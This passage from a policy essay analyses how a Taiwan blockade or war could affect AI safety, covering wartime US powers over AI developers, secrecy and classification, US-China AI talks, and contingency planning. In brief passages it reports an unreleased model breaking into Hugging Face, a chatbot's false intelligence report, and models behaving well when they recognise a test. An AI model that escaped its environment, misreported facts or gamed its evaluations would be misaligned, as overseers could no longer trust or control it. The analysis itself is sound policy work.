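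- In late August, Lin ruled for Anthropic again. She wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties" mainly because the company had criticized its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The case in Washington was still open, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) notes.

The Pentagon still listed Anthropic as a supply chain risk in early September, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

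Anthropic waited four weeks for a temporary ruling and six months for a fuller one. Even four weeks, which is quick for a court, would be a long wait during a blockade. Judges have also usually deferred more to the government during wars.

Other companies have been more accommodating. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A company that objects to an order in a crisis will know that its competitors are ready to take the work. But the government also risks losing support for the DPA. After Hegseth's threat, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the law against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). Democrats take control of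 both houses of Congress in January 2027, and the next renewal will be harder if they believe a president has abused the act.

### Early access and the White House accord

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that lets the government see leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter ten days later, and OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these events together as a licensing system in practice.

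The framework is confidential. In September a group of organizations asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)), but as of early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what officials test for or what happens when a model fails.

A second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is more public. AI companies signed it on September 29, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In December the White House announced that six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's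 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Auditors could be valuable in a crisis because they would already know the company and might be easier to clear for secret work than strangers. But the accord is voluntary and gives a company no legal ground for refusing a government order. An auditor without a clearance could also lose access to the most important evidence.

### What China can require of its companies

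China's government needs fewer legal arguments to control AI companies. Its 2017 intelligence law requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defense mobilization lets the state requisition civilian property and facilities if it pays compensation. Developers already have to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the Chinese public. A Chinese company could lobby officials against an order, but it would have almost no chance of winning a ruling like Lin's.

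The practical limits on Beijing have more to do with talent and money. It wants companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep their best researchers and sell abroad, and open military control would make both harder. Those concerns would matter less in a war.

### What the government can make secret

Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, American officials can classify information only if it belongs to the government, was produced by or for it, or is under its control. They therefore normally can't classify a safety paper that an AI company wrote with its own money. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the law treats as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone.

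AI companies could end up doing much of their work in secret, because contracts bring it under government control. If the Pentagon pays a developer to adapt a model for finding flaws in Chinese networks, officials can classify the adapted model, its test results and any dangerous behavior it shows. If the developer uses the same training method in its public model, its researchers will also have to be careful about what they publish on that method.

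Classified work requires clearances, which often take months to get. It is also usually split into compartments, so people see only what they need for their own task. Researchers who found a problem in one compartment might not be allowed to warn colleagues using the same technique in another.

Security clearances can exclude more of an AI company's staff than export controls do. Export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so they mainly affect staff with temporary visas and people abroad. Clearances normally require citizenship, which also excludes permanent residents, and investigators can turn down a naturalized citizen because of relatives in China. An AI company that moved its safety team into classified work could therefore lose more of the team than Anthropic did in June.

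### The fission papers and the Manhattan Project

Physicists tried secrecy before any government asked them to. In early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms could split, Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and that alone was enough to defeat the plan. That spring, the group's measurements made a chain reaction look possible to scientists in several countries, including Germany.

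In 1940, the physicists succeeded in getting authors to hold back sensitive papers on fission until after the war. Journals sent fission papers to a National Research Council committee organized by Gregory Breit, and withheld papers kept their original submission dates so that their authors would still get credit for being first. Enrico Fermi had already withheld his measurements of how well purified graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that it wouldn't work, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's paper would have corrected Bothe's error, though historians disagree about how much the error mattered because cost also affected the choice of heavy water.

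This is good evidence that scientists can organize secrecy quickly without a government order. It also shows how secrecy can make safety harder. Bothe's mistake survived because he couldn't read a rival's results, and an AI developer's mistaken belief that its model was safe could survive for the same reason. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

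The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb from 1942, put secrecy under military control. General Leslie Groves divided the work into compartments, and most workers didn't know what they were making. This nearly caused an accident at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos from Below* (1976) describes how staff stored uranium solutions without knowing that water sharply reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. The army had told them how much uranium a bomb required but not the physics behind it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, sent Feynman to explain and told him to say that Los Alamos could not answer for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The engineers redesigned the plant after Feynman's explanation.

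The Manhattan Project also vetted people poorly. In 1940 army investigators had advised against employing either Fermi or Szilard on secret work. They called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German", although Fermi had left Fascist Italy and Szilard was a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany. Officials hired them anyway, and the two men designed the first reactor. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed British security checks, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the bomb.

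Secrecy would work less well for AI than it did for fission research in 1940. Fission research had no paying customers then, while AI companies sell their models to the public and can't hide what those models do. Withholding the fission papers also worked partly because Germany was unsure that a bomb was practical. China already knows that advanced AI works, and its best models are only months behind American ones, so American secrecy could hide only the methods.

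Anyone with enough chips can also run a stolen model almost at once, whereas a stolen bomb design was useless without years of work on uranium or plutonium. This makes security more valuable for model weights than it was for fission papers, but it doesn't make security more valuable for a report that a safety test failed.

### Who would still be checking the models?

Foreign testers would probably lose access first. Britain's AI Security Institute examines leading American models before release, and under the June 12 letter its British staff would have needed a license to do so. American testers could continue if the government imposed only export controls, but they would need clearances if it classified the model or the results. A small nonprofit might have nobody who could get one quickly.

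Government testers would take over some of the testing that outsiders do now. They might see more than outsiders can, including training records and intelligence about attempts to steal the model. But their superiors might want to use the model urgently, and their reports would probably stay secret. If they underestimated a danger, nobody outside the government would be able to correct them.

The public could lose access to incident reports even if companies kept writing them. OpenAI told the public when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If that model had been working on a classified contract, officials could have classified the details, and other developers might never have learned what to look for. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a federal secrecy order would override it.

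Researchers could most easily keep sharing safety work by publishing it, because export controls generally don't apply to published information. A company could describe a monitoring method in an open paper even while it had to keep the model from foreigners. Informal exchanges would be harder. A researcher who wanted to send unpublished results to a colleague at another company would first have to ask who on the other team was a foreign national, and lawyers would often advise against sending the results.

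### More security, fewer reviewers

Secrecy has safety benefits. If a thief copies a model, its developer can't monitor, correct or switch off the copy, and loses the lead it meant to use for safety work. Government guards, background checks and counterintelligence could make theft much harder than a company could alone.

These benefits might come with weaker outside testing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five outside teams test a model, each with an independent 30 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If secrecy leaves only two teams with clearances, the chance falls to 51 percent (1 − 0.7²). Full access to the company's records might raise each of those two teams' chances to 45 percent, which would bring their combined chance to 70 percent (1 − 0.55²).

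With these numbers, the chance of missing the flaw rises from 17 to 30 percent. If a stolen model would be about as harmful as an undiscovered flaw, secrecy could still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of theft from 40 to 10 percent, but not if that risk was only 10 percent to begin with. Real teams often use similar methods and miss the same flaws, so losing three of them would matter somewhat less than the example suggests.

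The government could get most of the security benefits of secrecy without blocking all publication of safety findings. It could closely guard the weights and training methods while letting developers publish what went wrong in tests, after removing details that would help an attacker. This is harder in the cases Karnofsky pointed to in his nearcast, where explaining how a model failed also reveals how to build a better one.

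### The first 60 days of a blockade

Suppose China blockades Taiwan while the DPA is in force, and the United States sends convoys but isn't yet at war. An American developer has promised to reserve chips for safety, forbid fully autonomous weapons, pause training if a model becomes too dangerous, publish regular risk reports, and let British experts test its models.

On day 2, the Commerce Department sends a letter like the one of June 12. The British testers and any foreign nationals on the safety team lose access that day. In June, Anthropic's foreign employees waited about two weeks for an exemption, so the foreign staff in this example might regain access by day 16. The testers might wait much longer.

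On day 7, the Pentagon places a high-priority rated order. The developer must accept or reject it within ten working days, by day 21. Suppose the developer has 1,200 chips, of which 1,000 run AI agents and 200 monitor them, and filling the order takes 500 chips for agents. If the developer keeps monitoring everything at the same rate, the government's work uses 600 chips, and customers are left with 500 for their agents and 100 for monitoring. If it switches off all the monitors, customers get 700 for their agents. The order doesn't require this, but the developer could justify it to itself as only limiting the damage to its customers.

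On day 10, the Pentagon asks for the model without the ban on autonomous weapons. The developer refuses, the Pentagon labels it a supply chain risk, and the developer sues. If the court moves as fast as Judge Lin did in March, it issues a temporary ruling around day 37.

By day 30, the president might allocate AI chips across the whole industry. Officials could then reassign the chips reserved for safety tests to military work. This would be the most direct way to override the reserve and the least tested in court.

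On day 45, a test suggests that the developer's next model has reached the level at which the developer promised to pause. The government can demand the existing model, but it would have trouble showing that the Defense Production Act lets it order a company to finish one that nobody sells yet. Officials would be more likely to get the model finished by threatening the developer's contracts or reminding it that a competitor is still training.

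| Commitment | Power that could override it | Earliest likely effect | Developer's best defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by British experts | Export controls | Day 2 | Ask for an exemption |
| Chips reserved for safety | Allocation; priority orders indirectly | About day 30; day 21 for priority orders | Cut service to customers instead |
| No fully autonomous weapons | Priority or allocation orders, backed by procurement pressure | Day 10 onward | Sue |
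| Pausing a dangerous model | None clearly | Uncertain | Refuse to supply a new product |
| Public risk reports | Export controls or classification | The next report | Publish a redacted version and brief cleared reviewers |

Outsiders would have little power to enforce any of these promises. The DPA protects companies from being sued for damages when they break a contract to comply with a rated order, and that protection continues even when the rest of the law lapses. Most safety commitments aren't contracts, and developers revise them often, so a developer under pressure could rewrite a commitment before any official formally overrode it.

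## Would a shock leave AI development safer or more dangerous?

A Taiwan crisis in the last months before transformative AI would probably make AI development more dangerous. Several years earlier, the same crisis could make it safer or more dangerous. The chip shortage would give safety researchers more time, but a war would make governments less patient and less willing to talk to each other. A crisis would be most likely to help if it frightened both governments, ended without a war and left them worried about AI itself.

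### More time for safety research

If chip supply fell by four-fifths for two years, AI progress might be delayed by about a year. Safety researchers would then have an extra year before transformative AI arrived, and they could study each generation of models for longer before the next one replaced it.

That extra year is worth much less if safety research slows down too. Suppose a shortage lasts *D* years and delays AI by *d* years, and that safety research runs at a fraction *s* of its normal pace until the shortage ends. Researchers gain *d* years of work and lose (1 − *s*) × *D*. They come out ahead only if:

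*s* > 1 − *d* / *D*

If a two-year shortage delays AI by one year, safety research has to keep more than half its normal pace during the shortage for more of it to be done before AI arrives. If the delay is only eight months, the research has to keep more than two-thirds of its normal pace.

Some safety research would easily continue at half its normal pace, because designing tests or studying an existing model's written reasoning takes few chips. Other work takes many, such as training a model to hide a goal and then checking whether researchers can find it. A company that protects its safety budget seems able to maintain half the normal pace, but no company has publicly promised to protect that budget. The likely gain is therefore a few months of research, though there could be a net loss.

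### Would AI jump ahead when the chips came back?

An overhang is progress that one missing input holds back and that happens quickly once the input is available. During a chip shortage, researchers could keep inventing better methods but lack the chips to use them at full scale. When supply returned, developers would combine those methods with a large amount of new hardware. Critics made a similar objection in 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models.

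The same two-year shortage would cut new supply from 150 units a year to 30, so the world's AI computing power would grow only from 100 units to 160. In a normal year, useful computing power would grow 7.5 times (2.5 times from more chips and 3 times from better algorithms). The table shows what happens in the third year if algorithms triple the useful work again.

| Supply in the first year after the shortage | New units | Growth in useful computing power | Equivalent in normal progress |
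|---|---|---|---|
| Everything originally planned for that year | 937 | 21 times | 1.5 years |
| Twice the pre-crisis rate | 300 | 8.6 times | 1.1 years |
| The pre-crisis rate | 150 | 5.8 times | 0.9 years |
| Still a fifth of that rate | 30 | 3.6 times | 0.6 years |

AI jumps ahead only if new supply exceeds 240 units, 1.6 times the pre-crisis rate. That could happen after a blockade that left the fabs intact and didn't stop companies from building new ones elsewhere. It is very unlikely after an invasion that destroyed the fabs, because production would take years to recover.

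Even in the top row, AI would remain behind its old schedule, and the danger would come from the faster pace of progress. Google DeepMind's research agenda depends on researchers having time to try their safety methods on each generation of models, and they would have less time because 18 months of progress would happen in 12 months.

The jump would be smaller if developers used most of the new chips to serve customers, or if nobody had built the data centers and power plants to run them. It would also be smaller if progress on algorithms had stalled for lack of chips to test them on. The jump could be larger because some new methods may work only in training runs too large to attempt during a shortage. If those methods doubled useful computing power as soon as chips returned, the top row would rise to about 1.8 years of progress.

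A government could suddenly increase one developer's computing power without waiting for new chips. If it took over competitors' chips and raised that developer's share of the world's AI computing power from 12 to 36 percent, the developer would gain the equivalent of 1.2 years of normal growth (ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5) almost at once. The world's most advanced AI project would then speed up even though total computing power was growing slowly.

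### Tracking chips and alarming governments

An agreement to limit AI would require governments to know who has how many chips. A shortage would make this easier, because new chips would come from fewer fabs and a government that rationed them would have to keep a register of where they went. That register could still be useful after the crisis.

But a shortage would not help locate the millions of chips already in use. Higher prices would also make smuggling more profitable, and China would have no reason to tell an enemy how many chips its own fabs were making. Tracking would therefore improve mainly within the United States and its allies, but a treaty would also require better tracking in China.

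Alarm might lead governments to act, but a blockade of Taiwan would mostly alarm them about China and chip supply, so they would build fabs and warships. They are more likely to restrain AI after an AI does something frightening, such as when one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. A geopolitical crisis could include such an event, and the war with Iran nearly did.

In the spring of 2026, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, says CNN reported the incident on September 18. The Pentagon declined to comment.

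Eight days later, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Wang infers from the timing that the near miss led to the channel. Neither government has said so, and they had been planning talks on AI since May, so the story probably did no more than help.

### Why war could make developers less careful

A developer that is far ahead has time to stop and test its systems, but even a large lead makes AI safer only if the company uses that time carefully. A crisis would not always shrink the American lead. It would do so quickly mainly if a settlement gave China much of Taiwan's chip output.

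A smaller lead might even help with diplomacy, because a government that is far ahead has less reason to accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1969, when Soviet missile forces were close to matching American ones. However, missile forces stay roughly equal for years, while two AI projects at the same level may each expect to win within months.

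War also makes time spent on checks seem harder to justify. The analyst who stopped the boarding needed only to reread a report, whereas testing a new model thoroughly can take weeks. Armed forces have their own reasons to test, since commanders don't want weapons that fail. But ordinary reliability tests are more likely to expose a model that makes mistakes than one that behaves well because it recognizes the test.

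Safety work would probably lose chips early in a shortage. Monitoring that catches spies and thieves would be better protected, because it becomes more valuable in a war, than research into whether a future model might deceive its developers, since no customer urgently needs the results of that research.

Military use of AI would almost certainly spread beyond the Pentagon's existing agreements with AI companies. Armed forces that came to depend on a model during a war would be slow to give it up afterward, even if researchers found something wrong with it. A misaligned model could also do far more harm inside a military command system than in an office.

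### What securitization changes

The word securitization comes from the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their account, securitization happens when a leader declares that something threatens the nation's survival and the public or other officials accept this. The leader can then use emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. A government can therefore securitize AI even if the technology has not changed.

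The effect of a shock on safety depends on which threat the leader names. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The natural response to a threat from China's AI is to build faster, but emergency measures against AI that nobody can control could include a halt to training.

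Treating a technology as a security matter can also produce better safeguards. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code. But armed forces may resist safeguards that slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the codes for Minuteman missiles had been all zeros until 1977, though the US Air Force denies this.

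The main reason to doubt that wartime alarm would make AI safer is that a war over Taiwan would make China, rather than AI, the obvious threat. That would change only if there were a serious AI accident or if leaders were already worried about losing control of AI.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to talk about AI risks, but they have published few details. The talks continued despite the war with Iran, which delayed President Trump's trip to Beijing from early April to mid-May, according to *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. He and Xi Jinping then met twice more that autumn.

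Before meeting Xi in Washington in September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). The two governments still announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and the channel for incidents. Their official statements match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

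On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could help safety directly, because either side can share a good test without giving up any capability.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterward that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

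In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention guardrails. Xi also urges the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

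The incident channel is also unfinished. Two days before the summit, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Wang adds that they had not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China didn't want the United States to set the threshold alone.

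A crisis would remove few existing constraints, because no agreed text limits what either country may build. But it would deprive the two governments of the chance to turn the promises they have made into working arrangements. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI emergency. A channel for such talks would be most useful during a confrontation over Taiwan, when a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. If the confrontation comes soon, officials may never have used the channel.

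### What earlier crises did to arms control

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best example of a crisis that improved safety. The United States needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the following summer, the two governments had agreed on a direct teletype link, the original "hotline", and had signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

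Several things made this possible. The crisis ended without a war, and both leaders had seen how easily it could have led to one. Their diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and the public was very worried about radioactive fallout. But both countries kept testing underground, and the Soviet arsenal more than tripled by 1970, partly because Soviet leaders didn't want to back down from a weaker position again.

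Invasions had the opposite effect. In August 1968, Washington and Moscow were about to announce their first talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks started 15 months late. In June 1979, President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting such weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one.

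SALT II was already short of support in the Senate, so the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was not the only reason it was never ratified. The two countries still kept roughly to its limits until 1986, which suggests that an agreement can keep some of its value after relations collapse. That works best when each side can check on the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union could by counting missile silos from satellites. An AI agreement would be harder to check because satellites can't show what a data center is training.

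US-China talks have broken down over much less than an invasion. When US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China canceled three sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate change. Senior military contacts didn't resume until late 2023. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Even with a direct line, either side can refuse to talk. China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

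A Taiwan quarantine that ended in a negotiated retreat might lead to cooperation, as the Cuban missile crisis did. An invasion would be much more like the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, except that Americans and Chinese might be killing each other. A handful of cases can't settle the question, but they give little reason to expect AI cooperation to survive a war between the two countries.

### Timing, severity and what leaders believe

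A chip shortage takes time to slow AI development, so one that starts only months before transformative AI may come too late to delay it. Suppose transformative AI is six months away when the supply of new chips falls to a fifth of its previous level. After those six months, the world's total computing power would be about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. But the leading developer could double the computing power for its own project by reassigning chips that serve customers, which is equal to about nine months of normal growth. Its project might not slow down at all, while the pressures of war would apply immediately.

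An earlier crisis leaves time for talks to recover. Talks resumed about 15 months after each of the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the Pelosi visit. A delay that long would still leave governments time to reach an agreement if transformative AI is five years away, but not if it is one year away.

The table gives a judgment for each combination of timing, severity and leaders' beliefs. A mild crisis is a blockade of up to three months that ends in negotiations, and a severe one is a war that destroys the fabs. The third column shows whether leaders in both countries already regard AI as dangerous in itself, rather than mainly as a prize.

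| Timing | Severity | Do leaders fear AI itself? | Likely effect on safety | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years before | Mild | Yes | Somewhat safer | Low to moderate |
| Years before | Mild | No | Little change | Moderate |
| Years before | Severe | Yes | Slightly safer | Low |
| Years before | Severe | No | Unclear | Very low |
| Final months | Mild | Yes | Unclear | Low |
| Final months | Mild | No | More dangerous | Moderate |
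| Final months | Severe | Yes | More dangerous | Low to moderate |
| Final months | Severe | No | Much more dangerous | Moderate |

A mild crisis years before advanced AI arrives would barely delay it, so any safety benefit would come mostly from fear making leaders more cautious. A severe crisis would delay AI by a year or more but also leave behind military projects and mutual distrust. Whether the delay would outweigh that harm depends on how much safety research continues and how long the hostility lasts, and nobody can estimate either well. If a mild crisis came in the final months before advanced AI, leaders who already feared the technology might use it to agree on a halt, but they would have only weeks to negotiate with a country they had nearly fought.

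The rows marked "No" fit the current situation better. Trump and Xi both say that humans should stay in control of AI, but Trump opposes strong regulation, and his Treasury secretary talks as though everything depends on winning the race with China. A serious accident could change that within weeks.

If transformative AI arrives in four years and a crisis is equally likely at any point before then, the last six months account for only an eighth of the risk. A crisis would therefore most likely come earlier, when its effect is hardest to predict. The main exception would be a war provoked by AI, which would be more likely to come late.

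## Should AI safety plans include branches for geopolitical shocks?

AI safety plans should include branches for geopolitical shocks, but most plans need only a page for them. A branch is a part of a plan that applies only if a named event happens, with the actions decided beforehand. The best reason to write one is that some preparations take months and a crisis might leave only days. It can still be short, mainly because general preparations, such as a protected share of compute, help in almost any crisis.

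### The case for assuming continuity

A plan that assumes continuity can at least be specific, which is one reason Karnofsky held the world fixed in his nearcast. Nobody can carry out a plan that qualifies every step with "unless there is a war." But the exceptions can go in an annex, leaving the main plan unchanged. The number of branches should still be limited, since the people writing them could be doing safety work instead.

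Shocks are also too varied to script. At the start of 2026, few people would have predicted that the Commerce Department would use a rule about military intelligence to take two AI models off the market. The number of decisions to script also grows quickly. If a crisis can go three ways at each stage, a planner needs one decision at the outset, three after the first stage and nine after the second, for a total of 13. A third stage brings the total to 40.

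That is a good argument against long scripts, but it matters less if the branch is based on what the developer has lost. A blockade, an earthquake or an export ban can each leave a developer short of chips and force it to decide which work to cut.

Transformative AI may also arrive before any crisis. There is only about a one in ten chance that Taiwan is invaded within the next four years and before transformative AI arrives. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* concedes that its argument should carry less weight for anyone confident that the world will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030. A one in ten chance is high enough to justify planning for an invasion, but only on a small budget.

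A harder objection is that the people who write safety plans would have little influence in a war. This objection is strong for a major war, in which the government might decide how a developer uses its chips and an outside research group might lose access to the models altogether. It is much weaker for a quarantine, in which a developer would probably still control its own chips. Planners can also write for the people who would be in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) does this for a future in which the government has brought AI development into a single project.

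The best argument for continuity is that general preparedness covers most cases. Jackson (2026) argues similarly in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries and companies able to absorb and recover from accidents caused by AI could do well in many different futures, even if others develop advanced AI first. Spare chips and good contacts in government would likewise help after almost any shock.

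However, general preparedness doesn't replace a branch, though it is a reason to keep the branch short. A developer can have spare chips but nobody with the authority to refuse a sales manager who wants them. It may also need permission from others, such as an export license for a foreign tester, and officials can't prepare the license until somebody tells them what it is for.

Deciding early also makes it easier to protect safety work. In a shortage, every manager who needs more chips would have a reason to ask the developer to free some by switching off the systems that monitor its AI agents. Managers can more easily agree to a rule protecting those systems before a shortage, when nobody knows whose project would suffer. Executives could still break the rule later, but they would have to do it knowingly.

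### When is a branch worth its cost?

A branch is worth its cost when:

*p* × *q* × *v* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the shock happens while the plan is running and before transformative AI arrives, and *q* is the chance that the planner can still act. The branch would save a share *v* of the plan's value compared with improvising, and it would cost a share *c* of that same value.

If *p* is 10 percent, *q* is 50 percent and *v* is 20 percent, the branch justifies spending up to 1 percent of the plan's value (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01). The table varies these illustrative inputs.

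| Branch | *p* | *q* | *v* | Worth spending up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Blockade, at the higher forecasts | 25% | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Crisis in the last six months before transformative AI | 1.25% | 50% | 60% | 0.4% |
| Loss of sales in China for three months | 50% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| War in which the government takes over the chips | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |

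If adding each branch reduced the plan's value by 0.5 percent, the last three would fail the test for different reasons. A crisis in the final months could do enormous harm but is unlikely to happen then. A loss of sales in China is likely, but a company can handle it without a plan written in advance. In a major war, the planner would probably have lost control before the branch could help.

False alarms also reduce the value of a branch. A developer that halts a product launch because of a naval drill loses money, and its staff will take the next warning less seriously. If a branch has a 30 percent chance of starting by mistake and each mistake reduces the plan's value by 2 percent, false alarms reduce it by 0.6 percent on average. In the base case, that leaves only 0.4 percent to spend on the branch itself.

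A branch can also cover more than one shock. One triggered by a fall in chip deliveries would apply after a blockade, an invasion or a severe enough earthquake. If these events are unlikely to coincide, the chance of needing the branch is roughly the sum of their probabilities. This is another reason to define branches by what is lost rather than by what caused the loss.

The hardest input to estimate is *v*. It should measure the improvement over what capable people would do without a branch, but planners tend to compare their work with chaos instead. If *v* is actually 2 percent rather than 20, the base case justifies spending only 0.1 percent.

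### Planning without a reliable forecast

The rule needs a probability, and published forecasts of a blockade differ by a factor of at least six. Planners call this deep uncertainty. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, uses the term for situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or which numbers to put into it. Engineers and public planners often handle this by designing for a wide range of conditions or preparing a fallback. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, notes that neither approach needs a precise forecast.

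**Robust decision making** starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. Researchers at RAND set out the method in the early 2000s. It has roughly four steps:

1. Write down the plan and what would count as success.
2. Test the plan against many combinations of conditions, without deciding how likely each one is.
3. Find what the failures have in common. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes this as identifying the combinations in which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives.
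4. Change the plan and test it again.

For example, this can help a developer that owns 1,000 chips, expects 1,000 more this year and needs at least 150 for safety tests. The developer is considering three ways to reserve chips for the tests.

| Chips reserved for safety tests | Number in a normal year | Too few if deliveries fall below |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of new deliveries | 200 | 750 |
| A tenth of all chips | 200 | 500 |
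| The first 150 chips the developer owns | 150 | Always enough |

A developer can compare these rules without estimating the chance of a blockade. The first two look identical in a normal year, but reserving a share of all chips still works after a much larger loss. Reserving a fixed number works even if no chips arrive. All three fail if the government reassigns the chips, so the developer also needs a way to argue for its reserve.

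**Adaptive pathways** are for decisions that a planner can postpone. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described the approach in 2013, and Dutch flood planners use it. Planners estimate when each possible action will stop being good enough and choose signposts to monitor so that they can respond in time. They also check which other actions each one leaves open. For example, a city might raise a dike now and keep the land beside it free in case the dike needs to be higher later.

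Planners should therefore start with a decision they can adjust or undo. *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* (2023) expresses this mathematically, with one adaptable initial decision and a contingency decision for each way events might develop.

A signpost helps only if it appears early enough to complete the action it triggers. If a security clearance takes six months and a quarantine comes with two weeks' warning, the planner should apply for the clearance now. Moving chips from one project to another takes days, so that can wait for the signpost. Sorting actions this way shortens a branch, because the slow ones move into the main plan.

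**Scenario exercises** test whether people can carry out a plan. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through what they would do, while those in a live exercise use the real equipment and procedures, often in real time. Live exercises cost more but can reveal mistakes that a discussion would not reveal, such as a phone number that no longer works.

### What happens when events depart from the plan?

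The United Kingdom's experience with COVID-19 is a strong warning against relying on a single plan. The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, though in 2019 many people thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. *Module 1*, the first report of the official inquiry (Hallett, 2024), found that the government virtually abandoned the strategy when the pandemic began.

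The choice of disease may not have been the main problem. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) blames the failure on plans that did not anticipate people spreading the virus without symptoms. But infection without symptoms was also widespread in the influenza pandemics since 1918, according to a table in Hallett's report, so a good influenza plan should have allowed for it. Hallett also found that the strategy paid too little attention to prevention and that the country lacked a testing and contact-tracing system that it could expand quickly. Such a system would have been useful against many diseases.

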